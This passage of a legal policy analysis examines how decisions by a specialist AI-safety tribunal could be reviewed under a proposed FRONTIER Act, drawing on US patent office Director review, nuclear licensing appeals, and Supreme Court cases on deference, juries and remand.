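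The decision also stated that it was not a "final written decision", which the losing side can normally appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Boss Urges Court to Nix Challenge to His Powers* (2026) reports that Squires asked the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, to reject InComm's challenge on that ground. If this argument succeeds, a director could discard a panel's technical finding without any court examining the reason. An AI law should therefore specify that parties can appeal the agency head's ruling on a panel decision, whatever the head calls it.

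An agency head can also keep cases from reaching a panel. Kass (2026), in *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*, found that Squires, the head of the US patent office, had allowed 25.9 per cent of requests for review, compared with 58 to 68 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024. He also stopped 24 reviews that he had first thought worth considering. The Federal Circuit has repeatedly refused to intervene, rejecting three challenges on one day in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Rejects Trio of Tech Challenges to Patent Office Powers* (2026).

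Squires returned part of this gatekeeping to the judges in November 2026. Finnegan's *Back To The Board* (2026) explains that three judges will again decide whether a challenge is strong enough to proceed, while the Director can still refuse it on other grounds. A completely new panel will conduct the trial, so no judge will try a case they have already assessed at the first stage.

The Director sometimes delegates a review to other patent judges. USPTO's *Status of Director Review Requests*, a list running to June 2026, gives results for ten of these rehearing panels. Four left the original decision unchanged, and six changed it or set it aside. Seven took about a month. An AI tribunal could do the same to keep technical questions with specialists, but a 30-day appeal followed by a month-long rehearing would take longer than a 45-day provisional order lasts.

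### The nuclear commissioners

Under the rules in the eCFR before the November 2026 overhaul, the commissioners who review decisions by the US nuclear licensing boards could choose whether to hear a case. In choosing, they gave weight to whether a finding of fact was "clearly erroneous" or conflicted with a finding on the same fact in another case. A party who merely preferred a different reading of the evidence therefore had a weak claim to review.

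Checking panels' findings for conflicts would be useful in AI, because two panels could reach opposite conclusions about the same set of test questions. The reviewer would first have to check that the testers had used the same prompts and tools in both cases.

According to the NRC, specialist Appeal Boards began reviewing panels' nuclear licensing decisions in 1969, in place of the commissioners. The agency later let parties petition the commissioners directly instead. The 2026 overhaul shortened the commissioners' procedure further, the National Law Review reports. An AI tribunal could hardly staff a second specialist body from its small pool of candidates.

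### Facts and law in the courts

US courts normally accept an agency's finding of fact if a reasonable person could reach it on the evidence, even if the judges would have decided otherwise. But they decide questions of law for themselves.

Four Federal Circuit rulings from the summer of 2026 show the difference. The court upheld the patent board's findings about a signal-transmission patent because substantial evidence supported them (McDermott, 2026, *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB Win for Samsung Invalidating Signal Transmission Patent*). It also accepted the board's findings about a computer memory patent.

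The Federal Circuit partly set aside a Patent Trial and Appeal Board decision on cloud communication because the board had misread the patent (Mealey's *Obviousness Of Communication Patent Claims Partly Vacated By Federal Circuit* (2026)). In another case, the board had adopted an interpretation of a patent on voice-controlled web browsing without giving Google a real chance to respond (Mealey's *PTAB Failed To Explain Inconsistent IPR Decisions, Federal Circuit Rules* (2026)).

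Courts also used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide what a statute means, although they can consider the agency's view and must respect a law that leaves a choice to the agency. The ruling did not remove deference on facts.

Many AI disputes mix the two. In the earlier example, a chatbot gave usable help with growing a virus in 14 of 40 attempts. Suppose the panel also finds that an attacker with this help would still need about six months of laboratory work. The FRONTIER Act allows emergency orders against "imminent" risks, which include impending ones. The table shows how a court would probably treat each part of the dispute.

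| Question | Type | Likely treatment in court |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the model give usable help? | Fact | Accepts the panel's answer if the evidence reasonably supports it |
| How much longer would an attacker need? | Scientific prediction | Usually defers strongly |
| Can harm six months away be "impending"? | Law | Decides for itself |
| Is the danger from this model impending? | Mixed | Depends on whether the dispute is mainly about evidence or about the word |

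A court could accept every technical finding and still reverse the result because of how it interprets "impending." If the word means that the harm could happen before the order expires, six months is too long and the order fails. If it means that the danger will keep developing unless someone intervenes, the order stands.

The outcome in the last row is the hardest to predict. In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), a veterans' benefits case, the Supreme Court held that judges should defer on a mixed question if answering it mostly involves weighing evidence. The government would therefore argue that the AI dispute is about the attacker's progress, while the developer would argue that it is about the meaning of "impending".

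Congress could reduce the uncertainty by defining "imminent" as a number of days, or by expressly letting the regulator define it. A panel can also protect its work by making findings that fit either meaning. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB Obviousness Finding In DRAM Data Path Patent* describes how an alternative finding helped in the computer memory case. The board may have been wrong to rely on a document that the challenger had not cited for that purpose, but it had also found the same feature in the main document, so any mistake did not change the result.

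### When a jury decides a penalty

Some penalty cases must go to a jury, because the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees one in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own tribunal to fine someone for securities fraud. The Court reasoned that the fine was meant to punish and deter, like a penalty imposed by a court, and that the claim closely resembled ordinary fraud.

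A developer fined for lying to customers about a safety test would have a strong claim to a jury. A developer refused a licence or ordered to withdraw a model probably would not, since neither decision demands money as punishment. The claim is less certain for fines for breaking a purely technical rule, such as a duty to run a particular test. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Supreme Court let an agency tribunal impose penalties for breaches of new workplace safety rules. *Jarkesy* left that decision in place but read it narrowly.

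The FRONTIER Act would avoid the constitutional problem by requiring the Attorney General to sue for penalties in federal court. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would normally decide whether the developer had broken the law, and the judge would set the amount. The jury could not reconsider whether an emergency order was justified, but it might have to decide another technical question, whether the order covered a later model. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) applies an order to later models trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. If 8 per cent of a new model's training data came from the restricted model, jurors might have to decide whether that was substantial.

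Jurors would not need technical training, yet the earlier study of patent appeals suggests that their finding could be harder to overturn than a panel's.

### Sending the case back

A reviewer that finds a fault in the regulator's decision can return the case or replace the decision. It should return the case when a missing fact could change the result and only the regulator can readily obtain it, for example by repeating a test on a secure computer. It should replace the decision when the evidence is complete and supports only one result. If the regulator's order was based only on a flaw that the panel finds a patch has fixed, more testing would only delay the model's release.

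A merits panel may not need to return the case, because it can order extra tests itself, as in the earlier example of 80 more tasks. A court reviewing legality must normally judge the decision on the reasons the agency gave, so it will often return a decision that the agency could have justified on other grounds.

A case sent back to the panel can go on for years. Facebook challenged a patent owned by Express Mobile in 2021. In June 2025 the Federal Circuit set aside the board's ruling against the patent because the board had misread the word "style". The board ruled against the patent again seven months later. By then, a jury in another case had found that a different company failed to prove the patent invalid, and had awarded Express Mobile $170 million.

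In May 2026, USPTO Director Squires sent the panel's decision to three senior judges because the panel had not explained why it disagreed with the jury (Mondaq, *USPTO Director Sends PTAB Unpatentability Decision To Rehearing Panel*). The judges revived the patent claims. By September, Squires was asking the court to return the case again (Schliep, 2026, *Squires Wants Even More Review Of Patent From $253M Case*).

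An AI model may be obsolete within a year, whereas a patent lasts up to 20. An order returning a decision to a panel should therefore list the questions to answer, set a deadline, and cover only the faulty part of the decision. In June 2026, Squires returned only part of a decision because the board had not explained why its conclusion on one patent claim differed from a court's (Esfandiari, 2026, in *Squires Vacates-in-Part PTAB Decision Due to Board's Failure to Address Jury Verdict*).

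The reviewer must also decide whether the restriction stays in force during the new tests. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington weighed how serious the agency's error was against the disruption that cancelling its decision would cause. For an AI model, that disruption could include several weeks of public access to a dangerous capability.

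Cancelling an order would be especially risky under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and the provisional order ends when the final one begins. If a court cancelled the final order because the Secretary's reasons were poor, the Secretary could not just reissue it with better ones. The Secretary would first need a new provisional order, which requires materially different facts, and it is unclear whether repeating the same test would provide them. The court could avoid this by leaving the order in force, or suspending it, while the Secretary redid the work. The Secretary would then have to finish the work before the order lapsed, or else renew the order.

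### Safeguards and their costs

The panel can list its technical findings separately from its legal conclusions and give the evidence and uncertainty for each finding. One might read: "The model gave usable help in 14 of 40 attempts. The 95 per cent interval is about 22 to 50 per cent." If a court later rejects the panel's interpretation of a legal term such as "impending", the regulator can still use that finding.

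Requiring specific findings takes time, and a rigid list can force panels to make findings that nobody needs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has moved away from prescribing findings in the hearings it must hold even when nobody objects. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) removed two remaining lists of required environmental findings, partly because experience suggested that so much detail was unnecessary. Contested AI cases need findings more, but the law should require them only on disputed facts that affect the result.

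**Reasons for overruling a technical member.** If the two lawyers on a panel outvote its scientist on a technical question, they should explain which step in the scientist's reasoning they reject. The same duty should apply to an agency head who overrules the panel. Since September 2025, the patent office has required its judges to explain why they depart from an earlier tribunal's findings, in more detail when the evidence is much the same.

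Patent panels and juries may reach different results because they require different levels of proof. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a patent is invalid, a panel should rule against the patent, but a jury that needs "clear and convincing" evidence should leave it in place. Writing reasons for overruling a technical finding may take a day or two of a 30-day appeal, and it gives the losing side more to attack. But without written reasons, a later court cannot easily judge whether the overruling was sensible.

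A published dissent can help the next reviewer find possible weak points in a decision. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered a dispute over a plant for making reactor fuel at the Savannah River Site, its opinion noted that one board member had dissented on two issues and raised further concerns about cybersecurity (*CLI-15-09*, 2015). But publication can expose a member who hopes for reappointment to pressure, and a detailed technical dissent may reveal how to defeat a safeguard unless the tribunal edits it.

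**A limit on reversing facts.** The following rule would keep the agency head's power to correct serious mistakes:

*The Secretary may replace a panel's finding of technical fact only if new evidence contradicts it or no reasonable specialist could have made it on the evidence before the panel. The Secretary shall answer the finding, and any technical member's separate opinion, in published reasons. The parties may appeal the Secretary's decision to a court.*

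Such a limit might face a constitutional challenge, since *Arthrex* requires a Senate-confirmed official to be able to review the panel. The limit has some support in *Edmond v. United States* (1997), where the Supreme Court accepted that military appeal judges were lesser officials even though the court above them could not reweigh the facts if there was enough evidence. But a supervisor could also remove those judges from their posts, so the case does not guarantee that the limit would survive.

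The rule would also leave some wrong findings in place. In the earlier arithmetic, the agency head corrected 12 of the panel's mistakes, and a strict limit would block some of those corrections. Allowing new evidence reduces the harm, because a party that suspects a mistake can pay for another test. The Secretary should have to send the new results to the panel for comment. Otherwise, an agency could keep running tests until one gave the answer it wanted.

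Federal judges can appoint a technical adviser, though they seldom do. The adviser would explain the panel's findings without adding evidence, because a court reviewing legality normally considers only the material the agency had. Five days of work would cost about $6,700, based on IFP's estimate of the full cost of a technical employee. Finding an adviser without ties to either side would be harder than paying for one. The parties should be able to read and answer the advice, as the earlier sample rule allows for an assessor's advice.

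A panel can write a full decision for the parties and cleared judges, then publish an edited version, as the patent office already does with some confidential rulings. The public version of an AI decision could give the number of attempts to defeat the safeguards, the success rate and the type of danger, but leave out the prompts that worked. Editing takes staff time, and officials may remove embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones.

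The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and to give the reason for any deletion. The list does not include the result of a hearing on a provisional order or a refusal to lift an order, so if a panel heard those disputes, Congress would need to add the panel's decisions. Congress could also let a developer or a member of the public ask a judge to check whether a deletion was too broad. The bill has a similar check for evaluators' reports, but only government officials can request it, and the Under Secretary rather than a judge has 30 days to rule.
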